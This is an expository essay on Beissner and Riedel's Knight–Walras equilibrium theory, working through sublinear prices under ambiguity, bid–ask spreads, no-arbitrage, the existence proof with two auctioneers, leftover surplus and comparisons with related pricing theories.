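This ℓ is an expected value. If y ≥ 0, then ℓ(−y) ≤ 𝔼[−y] ≤ 0 by monotonicity, so ℓ(y) ≥ 0 and the weights of ℓ are not negative. Since ℓ(1) ≤ 1 and ℓ(−1) ≤ −1, the weights add up to one. Let 𝒫 be the set of all probability distributions whose expected values never exceed 𝔼. No member of 𝒫 gives x an expected value above 𝔼[x], and ℓ gives exactly 𝔼[x], so the maximum over 𝒫 is 𝔼[x].

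A second separating-hyperplane argument shows that 𝒫 is unique. If two closed convex sets differed, one would contain a distribution P outside the other. Some plan would then have a higher expected value under P than under every distribution in the other set, so the two sets would give that plan different values. Applying the fifth axiom to a plan that delivers one unit in a single state rules out priors that give that state zero probability.

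### Buying price, selling price and spread

With 𝔼 in place of the ordinary expected value, the forward price of a plan x becomes

Ψ(x) = 𝔼[ψx].

Beissner and Riedel interpret ψ(ω) as the spot price of grain in state ω, although no spot market opens.

Selling x is the same as buying −x. A buyer therefore pays Ψ(x) and a seller receives −Ψ(−x), which is the lowest expected value of ψx over 𝒫. The difference is the bid–ask spread:

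Ψ(x) + Ψ(−x) = max over 𝒫 of E_P[ψx] − min over 𝒫 of E_P[ψx].

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when ψx has the same expected value under every prior, a property that Beissner and Riedel call ambiguity-free in mean.

Suppose again that the probability p of a wet year lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and let ψ = (1, 2), the state price from Anna and Ben's economy with known odds.

| Plan (wet, dry) | Value ψx | Buying price | Selling price | Spread |
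|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 2) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

A sack of grain delivered only in a wet year and a sack delivered only in a dry year cost 1.8 when priced separately but 1.6 when priced together, because no single prior gives both years their highest probability. A sack delivered in either kind of year also has a spread, because its value still depends on the weather. The plan without a spread delivers twice as much grain in a wet year as in a dry year, because grain is half as expensive in a wet year.

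In the equilibrium with known odds, Anna's net trade was (−4, +2). Its value is now −4p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 8p, which is highest at p = 0.4, so the trade costs 0.8. Ben's opposite trade is worth 8p − 4, which is highest at p = 0.6, so it also costs 0.8. The two trades sum to zero, and under linear prices their costs would too. Here both costs are positive, so neither Anna nor Ben can afford the plan (6, 3).

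### A budget set with a kink

Anna may choose any plan c with 𝔼[ψ(c − e)] ≤ 0. The highest of several numbers is at most zero exactly when all of them are, so her budget set is the intersection of the linear budget sets for all the priors:

B(ψ, e) = ⋂ { c ≥ 0 : E_P[ψ(c − e)] ≤ 0 }, taken over all P in 𝒫.

Beissner and Riedel describe the plans in the budget set as robustly affordable. This set is convex because it is an intersection of convex sets. Each linear budget line passes through the endowment because keeping the endowment costs nothing under any prior.

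The boundary of Anna's budget set bends at her endowment. If she sells wet-year grain to buy dry-year grain, the most expensive prior is p = 0.4. She gets 0.4 for each wet-year sack and pays 1.2 for each dry-year sack, so she gives up three for one. If she trades the other way, the most expensive prior is p = 0.6, and a dry-year sack earns her only 1⅓ wet-year sacks. With known and equal odds, the rate was two for one in both directions. Each additional prior can only remove plans from the budget set. If 𝒫 contained every distribution, Anna could afford only plans that give her no more than her endowment in every state, so she could not exchange grain between states. Beissner and Riedel use this as their extreme case, although it violates their fifth axiom because some distributions assign zero probability to a state.

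The constraint prices the net trade c − e rather than the plan c, and this affects what Anna can afford. Her endowment (10, 1) would cost 6.8 to buy but would sell for only 5.2. The plan (6, 3) costs 6 to buy, so selling her whole endowment would leave her 0.8 short. She could have (6, 3) if the constraint let her spend the buying price of her endowment. If she sold the endowment and then bought it back, she would lose 1.6, while keeping it costs nothing.

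### No profit from splitting and combining

When the price of a bundle differs from the sum of the prices of its parts, it seems that somebody could profit by taking bundles apart or putting them together. Subadditivity prevents this. Cornet (2026), in *Pricing rules with market frictions*, gives a one-line argument that covers any number of trades. Suppose a trader buys the plans x₁, …, x_K, counting sales as purchases with a minus sign, and the deliveries cancel out in every state. Then

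0 = Ψ(0) = Ψ(x₁ + … + x_K) ≤ Ψ(x₁) + … + Ψ(x_K),

so the total cost is never negative and the trader earns nothing.

Beissner and Riedel's result about splitting a plan x into y and z follows in both directions. Buying x and selling the parts gives the list x, −y, −z, and buying the parts and selling x gives y, z, −x. For Urn II, a trader who buys the sure contract for $100 and sells the two bets receives $30 for red and $20 for black. A trader who buys the bets for $80 and $70 and sells the sure contract receives $100. Either way, the trader loses $50. If each bet sold at its lowest expected value instead, anyone could buy both for $50 and collect $100 whatever the colour.

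Another kind of arbitrage would be a free plan c that delivers something in some state and takes nothing in any other. If people always want more grain, no equilibrium can offer one. Suppose Ψ(c) ≤ 0 and an agent has chosen the plan ĉ. Adding c would give a net trade that costs

Ψ(ĉ + c − e) ≤ Ψ(ĉ − e) + Ψ(c) ≤ 0.

The agent could therefore have afforded the better plan ĉ + c, so ĉ was not the best choice.

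When prices aren't subadditive, arbitrage can exist even without a spread between buying and selling prices. Suppose there are three states, and a claim to one unit costs 0.4 if it pays in a single state and 0.6 if it pays in either of two. If a sure unit costs 1 and each claim's price is consistent with that of its complement, every claim has the same buying and selling price. But a trader can buy the claim on "state 1 or state 2" for 0.6, sell claims on the two states separately for 0.8, and keep 0.2, because the deliveries match exactly. Cornet, who studies prices outside the subadditive framework, therefore needs a separate assumption to rule out such combinations.

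### Who charges these prices?

Beissner and Riedel propose a market maker who knows only that the true probabilities lie in the set 𝒫 and values every claim under the least favourable prior "to stay on the safe side". They note that recent approaches to financial regulation favour such calculations, which Riedel calls stress testing. But the model's agents include no market maker, nor any dealer who could make a profit or loss. Like Walras and Debreu, Beissner and Riedel describe only the outcome of price formation.

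This leaves open why competition would not narrow the spread. Suppose Anna offers four wet-year sacks at the prices above and gets 1⅓ dry-year sacks, while Ben offers two dry-year sacks and gets 2⅔ wet-year sacks. A dealer who serves both keeps 1⅓ sacks in a wet year and ⅔ of a sack in a dry one, a sure profit whatever the odds. A rival could offer Anna 1½ dry-year sacks and Ben 3 wet-year sacks, still profit in both years, and take all the business. Further undercutting would push both rates towards two wet-year sacks for one dry-year sack, which is a linear price.

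The dealer's caution thus applies to Anna's trade and Ben's trade separately but not to the two together, since the combined position is worth 𝔼[0] = 0 under the same 𝔼. Beissner and Riedel do not reply to this objection, and their comparison with regulation does little to help them, because a stress test of the dealer's whole book would show no risk. Their comparison with Walras and Debreu is stronger, since the standard theory does not model the auctioneer either. But sublinear prices may let a newcomer make a sure profit by matching buyers and sellers, which linear prices rule out.

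The spread could survive if dealers had to cover the worst case of every contract separately. It could also survive if buyers and sellers arrived at different times, so that dealers held unmatched positions for a while. The spread would then compensate them for that exposure, and dealers who all knew the same 𝒫 and were equally cautious would have no reason to undercut each other. This second case does not fit easily, because everybody in the model trades at once.

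Other economists have modelled the dealer explicitly. Routledge and Zin study a financial intermediary who dislikes uncertainty, sets buying and selling prices for a derivative, and then chooses a portfolio to hedge the resulting position. Uncertainty can widen the spread, and in their example liquidity has short, sharp drops even though the environment does not change. Their dealer is a monopolist, so nobody can undercut the quotes. Aliyev and He, in *Ambiguous Market Making*, split the equilibrium spread into the part that a market maker who knew the odds would charge and a premium for ambiguity, which becomes a discount if the market maker likes ambiguity. In both models, ambiguity can affect the spread, but neither implies that a market with many traders will price every plan at its highest expected value over a common set of probabilities.

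### Sublinear prices without Knightian uncertainty

Prices of this form also arise in markets where everybody knows the probabilities. Beissner and Riedel regard this as a strength of their theory, because results that depend only on the form of the prices carry over to those markets.

Transaction costs provide the simplest case. Elyès Jouini and Hédi Kallal's *Martingale and Arbitrage in securities markets with transaction cost* (1995) finds that a market with bid–ask spreads is free of arbitrage exactly when some probability measure makes some price process between the bid and ask prices a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its current value. The minimum cost of obtaining a claim by trading is its highest expected value over all such measures.

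For example, suppose a riskless bond costs 1 and pays 1. A second security pays 1 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and traders can buy it for 0.6 and sell it for 0.4. The measures with p between 0.4 and 0.6 fit these quotes. To obtain the payoff (x₁, x₂), a trader holds x₂ bonds and x₁ − x₂ units of the second security. This costs x₂ + 0.6(x₁ − x₂) if x₁ > x₂ and x₂ + 0.4(x₁ − x₂) if x₁ < x₂, which equals the maximum of px₁ + (1 − p)x₂ over the interval. The prices are the same as with Anna and Ben's set of priors, but here they reflect a trading fee.

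Beissner and Riedel leave open whether transaction costs can produce every sublinear price, and they conjecture that some restriction is necessary. No restriction is needed if there is a single period, there are finitely many states, and the set 𝒫 has finitely many corners. Each flat side of 𝒫 is then an upper limit on the expected payoff of some security. Suppose the market lists each of these securities with an asking price equal to its limit and a bid price equal to its lowest expected payoff over 𝒫. The probability measures that put every security's expected payoff between its bid and asking prices are then exactly those in 𝒫. A set with a curved boundary would require infinitely many securities.

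In an incomplete market, the available securities may not reproduce a claim exactly, but its seller can still buy a portfolio that pays at least as much in every state. The cost of the cheapest such portfolio is the claim's superhedging price. Araujo, Chateauneuf and Faro (2010), in *Pricing rules and Arrow Debreu ambiguous valuation*, use an example with three states and two securities, (1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 1), which both cost 1 and have no spread. The probability measures that agree with these prices have the form (α, α, 1 − 2α), with α between 0 and ½. A claim to one unit in state 1 therefore has a superhedging price of ½, the largest possible value of α. The seller can cover the claim at that price with half a unit of the second security, which pays (1, 0, ½).

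This portfolio also pays half a unit in state 3, where the claim pays nothing. The plan (1, 0, 0) is therefore dominated, because another plan costs the same, pays at least as much in every state, and pays more in one. Araujo and colleagues proved that a sublinear price is the superhedging price of a market without trading frictions exactly when the undominated plans are the same as the plans without a spread. In the example, both sets consist of the plans with x₁ + x₂ = 2x₃.

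Beissner and Riedel do not impose this condition and describe their setup as more general for that reason, but their fifth axiom actually excludes all such prices except linear ones. Suppose y pays at least as much as x in every state and more in one. Let P be a prior at which x reaches its highest expected value. Since P gives every state a positive probability,

𝔼[y] ≥ E_P[y] > E_P[x] = 𝔼[x],

so no plan is dominated. The condition of Araujo and colleagues then requires that no plan has a spread, which makes the price linear. Araujo and colleagues avoid the conflict by requiring only one strictly positive measure in the set. In their example, α can be zero, and someone who sells the claim to state 1 gets nothing for it. Still, restricting α to values from 0.01 to 0.49 would restore the fifth axiom and barely change any price.

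Araujo and colleagues also discuss prices of the type found for Urn II. Each price is the average of an ordinary expected value, calculated with 60 red balls, and the highest possible payoff. For red this gives ½ · 60 + ½ · 100 = 80, and for black ½ · 40 + ½ · 100 = 70. The spread is half the difference between the best and the worst payoff. No incomplete market without frictions could produce these prices, because no plan is dominated but every uncertain plan has a spread.

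Beissner and Riedel report that Castagnoli, Maccheroni and Marinacci characterised insurance premiums that consist of a fair premium plus a charge for ambiguity, which is the largest difference between the expected damages under any two priors. Suppose a loss of 100 occurs in a wet year, whose probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With a fair premium based on a probability of ½, the insured person pays 50 + 20 = 70. This premium is also sublinear, but it exceeds 60, the highest expected loss over 𝒫, so it corresponds to a wider set of priors than the one that describes the uncertainty, with probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7.

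Prices that satisfy put–call parity need not be sublinear. A call option pays the amount by which an asset's value exceeds an agreed strike price, and a put option pays the amount by which it falls short. Buying a call and selling a put therefore gives the same payoff as owning the asset and owing the strike price, and parity requires the two positions to cost the same. Cornet reports that Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci showed in 2015 that prices in a market with frictions satisfy parity and monotonicity exactly when they are discounted Choquet expectations, which use the same kind of weights on events as Choquet expected utility. These prices are sublinear only if the weights satisfy a further condition, which fails for the three-state prices of 0.4 and 0.6 above.

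Sublinear valuation can also be derived without starting from any probabilities. In *Viability and Arbitrage under Knightian Uncertainty*, Burzoni, Riedel and Soner (2021) start from a common ordering of contracts. They derive sublinear pricing measures from the absence of arbitrage, which they show is equivalent to the economic viability of asset prices.

### Was equilibrium with such prices new?

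Beissner and Riedel write that the papers they cite on incomplete markets, transaction costs and insurance do not study equilibrium, and that their own work fills this gap. The earlier version of their paper, *Knight–Walras Equilibria*, notes that Aliprantis, Tourky and Yannelis studied sublinear prices in general equilibrium in 2001. Economists were studying transaction costs even before then.

In Duncan Foley's 1970 model of costly marketing, every good has a buying price and a lower selling price. The difference pays for the resources used to bring buyers and sellers together. Foley proved that an equilibrium exists. In 1971 Frank Hahn analysed equilibrium with transaction costs in markets that reopen over time, and found that it can be inefficient.

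Foley's prices are sublinear in the net trade. If b(ω) is the buying price and s(ω) the selling price in state ω, a net trade z costs

Σ [ b(ω) · max(z(ω), 0) − s(ω) · max(−z(ω), 0) ],

which is the highest value of Σ q(ω)z(ω) over all prices q that lie between s and b in every state. With two states, the budget set is the same as under Knightian uncertainty. If wet-year grain costs 0.6 to buy and brings 0.4, and dry-year grain costs 1.2 and brings 0.8, Anna can afford exactly the plans that she could afford when p was between 0.4 and 0.6.

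With three states, the two theories differ. Let 𝒫 consist of (½, ¼, ¼), (¼, ½, ¼) and the averages of these two, and let ψ equal 1 everywhere. Someone who sells one unit in each of the first two states receives ¾, because every prior gives these states a combined probability of ¾. That is enough to buy three units in state 3. If the market instead charged a separate spread in each state, the same person would receive only ¼ for each unit sold and could buy only two units in state 3. Under a set of priors, a trader pays no spread on uncertainties that offset each other within a single trade, but still pays one on uncertainties that offset each other between two people.

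A second difference is that in Foley's model, marketing uses up the goods that buyers and sellers lose to the spread between the two prices. In a Knight–Walras equilibrium, no activity uses up such goods, so any that buyers and sellers lose are left over.

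## Does an equilibrium with sublinear prices always exist?

An equilibrium with sublinear prices exists under much the same conditions as an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium, provided that some goods are allowed to be left over. If total consumption must equal the total endowment in every state, there may be no equilibrium.

### The definition

A Knight–Walras equilibrium consists of a state price ψ, nowhere negative, and an allocation (c₁, …, c_I) with two properties:

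1. The allocation is feasible: Σᵢ(cᵢ − eᵢ) ≤ 0 in every state.
2. Each agent's plan is the best affordable one: 𝔼[ψ(cᵢ − eᵢ)] ≤ 0, and every plan d with Uᵢ(d) > Uᵢ(cᵢ) has 𝔼[ψ(d − eᵢ)] > 0.

Apart from the 𝔼 in the second condition, this is the definition of an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium. The first condition is an inequality in both definitions, which is harmless under linear prices because nothing of value remains unconsumed in equilibrium.

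If 𝒫 contains a single prior, 𝔼 is an ordinary expected value and the two kinds of equilibrium coincide. At the other extreme, 𝒫 contains every distribution and nobody can exchange grain between states. Agents who always want more grain then keep their endowments at any strictly positive ψ, so every such ψ is an equilibrium price. Beissner and Riedel point out that this outcome is generally inefficient.

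### What the theorem assumes

Beissner and Riedel prove that an equilibrium exists if endowments and utility functions meet a few conditions, most of them standard.

| Assumption | Its role |
|---|---|
| Every endowment is positive in every state | Budget sets do not jump when prices change |
| Utility is continuous | Best affordable plans exist, and limits of best plans are best plans |
| Utility is semi-strictly quasi-concave: if c is better than c′, so is any mixture of the two | The set of best plans is convex, and a temporary cap on consumption makes no difference |
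| Utility is monotone: more grain is never worse | None in the existence proof |
| Agents are never satiated: some plan is always better | None in the existence proof, but agents spend their whole budgets |

These conditions allow for maxmin, smooth and variational preferences. They exclude Bewley's incomplete preferences, which no single utility function represents.

Beissner and Riedel also allow for agents who have many equally good choices. Suppose Carla, with endowment (1/3, 2/3), is risk-neutral and ranks plans by their lowest expected amount, with the probability of state 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. At equal state prices, she must give up 1½ units in state 2 for each extra unit in state 1. She is indifferent to trading at this rate until her plan gives her the same amount in both states, so every plan between her endowment and (7/15, 7/15) is equally good. If every agent had a single best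 choice, a textbook proof would need only small changes, but Beissner and Riedel wanted to include cases like Carla's.

Without the condition on endowments, an equilibrium can fail to exist. Suppose Anna has one sack of grain in a wet year and one in a dry year, but cares only about wet years. Ben has one sack in a dry year and none in a wet year, and always wants more grain in either. If both state prices are positive, Anna sells her dry-year grain to buy wet-year grain, so she wants more than the one wet-year sack that exists. If dry-year grain is free, Ben wants an unlimited amount of it, and if wet-year grain is free, Anna does. This happens with both linear and sublinear prices. Beissner and Riedel mention that a weaker condition would be enough, under which every agent can always choose some plan that costs less than their endowment.

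### The proof

Debreu proved existence by treating the market as a game. Consumers choose plans, and a fictitious auctioneer chooses prices, which determine what consumers can afford. Beissner and Riedel add a second auctioneer, who chooses a prior.

They first cap consumption, because if grain in some state were free, people could ask for unlimited amounts and there might be no best plan. For now, nobody may consume more than twice the total endowment ē in any state. Multiplying all state prices by the same positive number changes no budget, so we can also require that the prices add up to one.

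The next step is to show that budget sets vary continuously with ψ, which has two parts. First, a limit of affordable plans must be affordable. This holds because the cost 𝔼[ψ(x − e)] varies continuously with both ψ and x. Second, a plan x that is affordable at ψ must have affordable plans close to it at nearby prices. The difficult case is a plan that uses up the whole budget, since a slight change in prices can put it out of reach. Compare it with consuming half the endowment, which costs

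𝔼[ψ(½e − e)] = ½ 𝔼[−ψe] < 0.

The cost is negative because the endowment is positive everywhere and, by the fifth axiom, anyone who gives up something of value gets paid for it. For example, with Anna's original endowment (10, 1), ψ = (1, 2) and p between 0.4 and 0.6, selling half the endowment brings in 2.6. By sublinearity, a mixture of x with a little of ½e also has a negative cost, so it stays affordable when prices change slightly, and we can choose it as close to x as we like.

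This step would fail if 𝒫 contained every distribution. Anna can have as much dry-year grain as the cap allows when it is free, but no more than her endowment at any positive price. The theorem therefore does not cover this case, although keeping the endowments is still an equilibrium.

Berge's maximum theorem now applies to consumers' demand, because each consumer maximises a continuous function over a compact set that varies continuously. A best plan therefore always exists, and when best plans converge as the set changes, their limit is a best plan in the limiting set. Semi-strict quasi-concavity and continuity make each consumer's set of best plans convex.

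The Walrasian auctioneer takes the consumers' plans x₁, …, x_I and a prior P as given, and chooses the state price ψ that maximises the value of excess demand,

E_P[ψ Σᵢ(xᵢ − eᵢ)].

This puts the price on the states where the shortage, multiplied by the state's probability, is greatest. The Knightian auctioneer takes the plans and ψ as given and chooses a prior P in 𝒫 to maximise the same expression. Each auctioneer maximises a linear function over a convex, compact set, so the set of best choices is convex and, by Berge's theorem, upper hemicontinuous in what the auctioneer takes as given.

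The proof then applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to all these choices together. Suppose a rule assigns to each point of a convex, compact set a non-empty, convex subset, and that limits of assigned points are assigned to the limits of the original points. Then at least one point belongs to its own assigned subset. Here a point consists of a prior, a plan for each consumer and a state price, and the rule assigns to it everybody's best responses. At a fixed point (P̄, x̄₁, …, x̄_I, ψ̄), every participant's choice is a best response to the others.

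It remains to check that this outcome is an equilibrium. Let z = Σᵢ(x̄ᵢ − eᵢ) be excess demand. For every state price ψ,

0 ≥ Σᵢ 𝔼[ψ̄(x̄ᵢ − eᵢ)] ≥ 𝔼[ψ̄z] = E_P̄[ψ̄z] ≥ E_P̄[ψz].

The first inequality follows from summing the budget constraints, and the second from subadditivity. The equality holds because the Knightian auctioneer chose P̄, and the last inequality holds because the Walrasian auctioneer chose ψ̄. If ψ is one in a single state ω and zero elsewhere, the chain gives P̄(ω)z(ω) ≤ 0. Since P̄(ω) is positive, z(ω) ≤ 0. This holds for every state, so the allocation is feasible.

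Finally, each x̄ᵢ remains optimal when we remove the cap. Nobody consumes more than ē in any state, so everyone is well below the cap of 2ē. If a consumer could afford a better plan above the cap, mixing a small enough share of it into x̄ᵢ would give a plan below the cap. This mixture would be affordable because the budget set is convex, and better than x̄ᵢ by semi-strict quasi-concavity. This contradicts the fact that x̄ᵢ is the best affordable plan below the cap.

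### Is the second auctioneer necessary?

Beissner and Riedel interpret the proof as a description of the market, in which Adam Smith's invisible hand consists of two auctioneers. Debreu's proof requires only one because the prior is fixed.

Kakutani's theorem requires the set of best prices to be convex, and this can fail if a single auctioneer maximises 𝔼[ψz]. Suppose demand exceeds supply by one sack in each year, p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and ψ = (s, 1 − s). The value of excess demand is the larger of 0.6 − 0.2s and 0.4 + 0.2s. It is 0.6 at s = 0 and s = 1 but 0.5 at s = ½, so the set of best prices consists of two separate points. With two auctioneers, each has a linear objective, so each one's set of best choices is convex.

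There is a shorter way round it, however. Take any prior P₀ from 𝒫 and let one auctioneer value excess demand under P₀ alone, while consumers still face sublinear budgets. At the fixed point,

E_P₀[ψz] ≤ E_P₀[ψ̄z] ≤ 𝔼[ψ̄z] ≤ 0 for every ψ,

and feasibility follows as before. So the Knightian auctioneer is not needed for the theorem.

Each consumer pays according to whichever prior makes their own trade most expensive, so P̄ is also not the prior at which the market trades. If total consumption equals the total endowment, then excess demand z is zero and has the same value under every prior, so the Knightian auctioneer's choice of P̄ is arbitrary.

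### Goods left over at positive prices

With linear prices, Walras' law implies that any good left over in equilibrium has a price of zero. Every agent spends the whole budget, so each net trade has a value of zero. Because prices are linear, the value of total excess demand is the sum of these values, which is also zero. In equilibrium no state has positive excess demand and no state price is negative, so the value of excess demand is at most zero in each state, and it must be exactly zero in each for the total to be zero. If somebody always wants more grain in every state, all state prices are positive and markets clear exactly.

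With sublinear prices, only a weak form of the law remains:

Ψ(Σᵢ(cᵢ − eᵢ)) ≤ Σᵢ Ψ(cᵢ − eᵢ) = 0.

This cannot rule out a surplus, because every feasible allocation satisfies it anyway: a plan that is nowhere positive never has a positive price.

We can calculate what the surplus is worth. Write s = Σᵢ(eᵢ − cᵢ) for the surplus and ξᵢ = ψ(cᵢ − eᵢ) for the value of agent i's trade in each state. Since 𝔼[ξᵢ] = 0 for every agent, any prior P in 𝒫 gives

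E_P[ψs] = Σᵢ ( 𝔼[ξᵢ] − E_P[ξᵢ] ).

Each term on the right is the amount an agent overpays, judged by the prior P. In the trades from the discussion of dealers, Anna gives four wet-year sacks for 1⅓ dry-year sacks, and Ben gives two dry-year sacks for 2⅔ wet-year sacks. If ψ = (1, 2) and both years are equally likely, each gives up grain worth 2 and receives grain worth 1⅓, so each overpays by ⅔. The 1⅓ wet-year sacks and ⅔ of a dry-year sack left over are worth 1⅓, the sum of the two overpayments.

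When all state prices are positive, the surplus is therefore zero only if nobody overpays under any prior, which means that the value of every agent's trade is ambiguity-free in mean. The existence theorem does not guarantee this. For example, in Carla and David's economy with logarithmic maxmin utility and p between 0.4 and 0.6, one equilibrium leaves a fifteenth of the good unconsumed in each state, and no equilibrium clears the market exactly.

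Only relative prices matter here, so making grain cheaper in one state makes it relatively more expensive in another. Prices therefore can't fall in every state at once to clear unsold goods. If there is a surplus in every state and demand varies continuously, a small change in relative prices still leaves a surplus in every state, so a whole range of state prices satisfies the definition of equilibrium.

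The proof yields only some of these equilibria. The Walrasian auctioneer puts a positive price only on states where P̄(ω)z(ω) is highest, so this product must be the same in all states with a positive price. If all state prices are positive, an equilibrium from this proof has a surplus either in every state or in none.

### Who receives the surplus?

Taken literally, the definition lets people throw the surplus away, though none of the agents in the model do. They would all like more grain, but they have spent their budgets and the surplus has a positive price.

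It seems more natural to give the surplus to the cautious market maker whom Beissner and Riedel describe. Total consumption then equals the total endowment, and the equilibrium conditions for everyone else stay the same. But the market maker becomes another consumer, whose welfare has to count when judging efficiency.

A third possibility is to return the surplus to the agents, as a government might return the revenue from a tax. If agent i receives tᵢ, the budget constraint becomes 𝔼[ψ(c − eᵢ − tᵢ)] ≤ 0. The payments and the agents' trades depend on each other, so an equilibrium would have to determine both together. This is a different equilibrium concept, and the existence theorem does not cover it.

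### From the 2016 version to the published article

The May 2016 version of *Knight–Walras Equilibria* already defines feasibility as an inequality and proves existence with two auctioneers. It assumes concave utility, which is slightly stronger than semi-strict quasi-concavity. A corollary also states that markets clear exactly, on the grounds that people can always find a better plan nearby. That property ensures that they spend their whole budgets, but inferring exact clearing from this requires the value of their combined trades to equal the sum of the values of the individual trades, as it does under linear prices.

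The later preprint by Beissner and Riedel replaces this corollary with results on arbitrage. It also omits a proposition that total demand without a cap always exists and is bounded. That proposition fails when grain in some state is free. The existence proof never relied on either claim. However, several later arguments in the preprint still treat market clearing as an equality, including the example in which two agents do not trade.

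Beissner and Riedel released a working paper in August 2018, and *Econometrica* published the article in January 2019. The article's page on the journal's site shows no correction. In lectures on the article in January 2025, Riedel still defined feasibility as an inequality and presented the no-trade example. The existence theorem is correct with that definition. Results that rely on exact clearing need it as an additional assumption, and some economies have no equilibrium in which markets clear exactly.

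### A theory with the opposite curvature

*A Theory of Value with Non-linear Prices* (Aliprantis, Tourky and Yannelis, 2001) gives an earlier existence theory for nonlinear prices. Its prices value a bundle at least as highly as its parts combined, which is the reverse of sublinear pricing, although the 2016 version of Beissner and Riedel's work describes the paper as a study of sublinear prices.

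In this theory an auctioneer may charge each consumer i a different linear price pᵢ. The value of a bundle x is the most revenue the auctioneer could earn by dividing it among the consumers:

V(x) = sup { Σᵢ pᵢ · yᵢ : consumer i can consume yᵢ, and Σᵢ yᵢ ≤ x }.

If everyone can consume any non-negative plan and there are finitely many states, V is linear, because the auctioneer sells the grain in each state to whoever pays most for it. V can be nonlinear when people differ in what they can consume. Suppose Ben cannot tell wet years from dry ones, so he must consume the same amount in both. Anna pays 1 per sack in either kind of year, and Ben pays 2 per sack. A sack delivered only in wet years, or only in dry years, is worth 1, because only Anna can use it. The two sacks together are worth 4, because Ben can use the pair.

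With such prices, people could profit by combining bundles, so Aliprantis and colleagues must rule this out in their definition of equilibrium. In one version, the value of the total endowment must equal the sum of the values of what people consume. A stricter version applies a similar condition to groups of consumers, including groups with more consumers of some types than of others. Knight–Walras equilibrium needs no such condition, because subadditivity prevents gains from splitting or combining plans.

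The motives for nonlinear prices also differ. Under Beissner and Riedel's assumptions, an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium would exist as well. Aliprantis and colleagues wanted to cover economies where linear prices fail, such as Monteiro and Tourky's example, which has only three goods and no Walrasian equilibrium. Aliprantis and his coauthors separate the feasible allocations from the preferred ones with a hyperplane in the space of all allocations. Because an allocation lists a bundle for each consumer, the hyperplane gives a separate price for each consumer.

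The opposite curvature also leads to opposite results about efficiency. Suppose (xᵢ) is an equilibrium allocation in the theory of Aliprantis and colleagues, and that everyone prefers another feasible allocation (dᵢ). In equilibrium, nobody's preferred bundle is worth less than their own, so V(dᵢ) ≥ V(xᵢ) for everyone. But if ω is the total endowment,

Σᵢ V(dᵢ) ≤ V(Σᵢ dᵢ) ≤ V(ω) = Σᵢ V(xᵢ),

so all these values must be equal. Someone with a bundle of positive value would then still prefer a slightly smaller dᵢ, which is worth less than xᵢ, and this is a contradiction. The allocation is therefore efficient. The same condition makes any leftover goods worthless, since V(Σᵢ xᵢ) = V(ω). With sublinear prices the first inequality points the other way, and neither conclusion follows.

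## When is it also an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium?

When 𝒫 contains several priors, an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium may stop being an equilibrium once prices become sublinear. It remains one only if each agent's net trade has the same value under all priors. Beissner and Riedel raise the question because, when the uncertainty enters through Bewley's incomplete preferences instead, every Arrow–Debreu equilibrium for one of the priors remains an equilibrium.

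### Plans with the same mean under every prior

A plan ξ is ambiguity-free in mean if there is a number k with

E_P[ξ] = k for every P in 𝒫.

The set of all such plans is called L. It always contains the constant plans, and what else it contains depends on 𝒫.

With two states and probability p for state 1, the plan (x₁, x₂) has expected value x₂ + p(x₁ − x₂). If p can vary at all, this value stays the same only when x₁ = x₂, so L consists of the constant plans.

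Now suppose there are three states and 𝒫 contains the priors (½, q, ½ − q), with q between 0.2 and 0.3. Half of all years are wet, say, and the dry half divides into years with a spring drought and years with a summer drought, in proportions that nobody knows exactly. The expected value of a plan is

½x₁ + ½x₃ + q(x₂ − x₃),

which is the same for every q exactly when x₂ = x₃. A plan in L may therefore deliver one amount in wet years and another in dry years, but the amount cannot depend on the kind of drought.

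L is a subspace, because adding two plans in L or multiplying one by a number gives another plan in L. It is smaller than the whole space whenever 𝒫 contains two different priors P and Q. Every plan x in L must then satisfy

Σ (P(ω) − Q(ω)) · x(ω) = 0.

Some plans violate this equation. For x = P − Q, for example, the left-hand side is a sum of squares that are not all zero. L therefore has at least one dimension fewer than the space of all plans, and it loses another for each further independent direction in which the priors differ:

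dimension of L = number of states − dimension of 𝒫.

| Set of priors | Dimension of 𝒫 | Plans in L |
|---|---|---|
| A single prior | 0 | All plans |
| Two states, p from 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 | Constant plans |
| Three states, (½, q, ½ − q) | 1 | Plans with x₂ = x₃ |
| Any number of states n, full-dimensional 𝒫 | n − 1 | Constant plans |

In the last row, 𝒫 contains a small ball of probability measures around some prior, so we can move a little probability from any state to any other without leaving 𝒫. This shift must not change the mean of a plan in L, so the plan delivers the same amount in both states.

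L depends only on the directions in which the priors differ, not on how far apart they are. With two states, L is the same whether p runs from 0.4 to 0.6 or from 0.499 to 0.501.

Plans in L also behave under 𝔼 as they would under an ordinary expected value. If ξ is in L, then

𝔼[η + ξ] = 𝔼[η] + 𝔼[ξ] for every plan η,

because ξ adds the same number to the expected value of η under every prior. No other plans have this property, since setting η = −ξ gives 𝔼[−ξ] = −𝔼[ξ]. A trade whose value lies in L thus costs the same alone as in a bundle.

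The concept is older than sublinear equilibrium, and Beissner and Riedel trace it partly to work on tastes. In *Ambiguity aversion and trade*, de Castro and Chateauneuf found that when endowments are unambiguous, greater ambiguity aversion reduces trade for a very general class of preferences, and sometimes eliminates it.

### Which Arrow–Debreu equilibria survive

Keep everybody's endowment and utility function fixed, and change only the way the market prices plans. Let P be a prior in 𝒫, and let ψ and (cᵢ) form an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium when plans cost E_P[ψx]. Beissner and Riedel's equivalence theorem states that ψ and (cᵢ) also form a Knight–Walras equilibrium for 𝒫 exactly when the value of every agent's net trade,

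ξᵢ = ψ(cᵢ − eᵢ),

lies in L.

Suppose first that all the ξᵢ lie in L. Agent i could afford cᵢ under P, so E_P[ξᵢ] ≤ 0. Every other prior gives ξᵢ the same mean, so 𝔼[ξᵢ] ≤ 0 and agent i can still afford cᵢ. The plan cᵢ remains the best choice because adding priors can only remove plans from the budget set.

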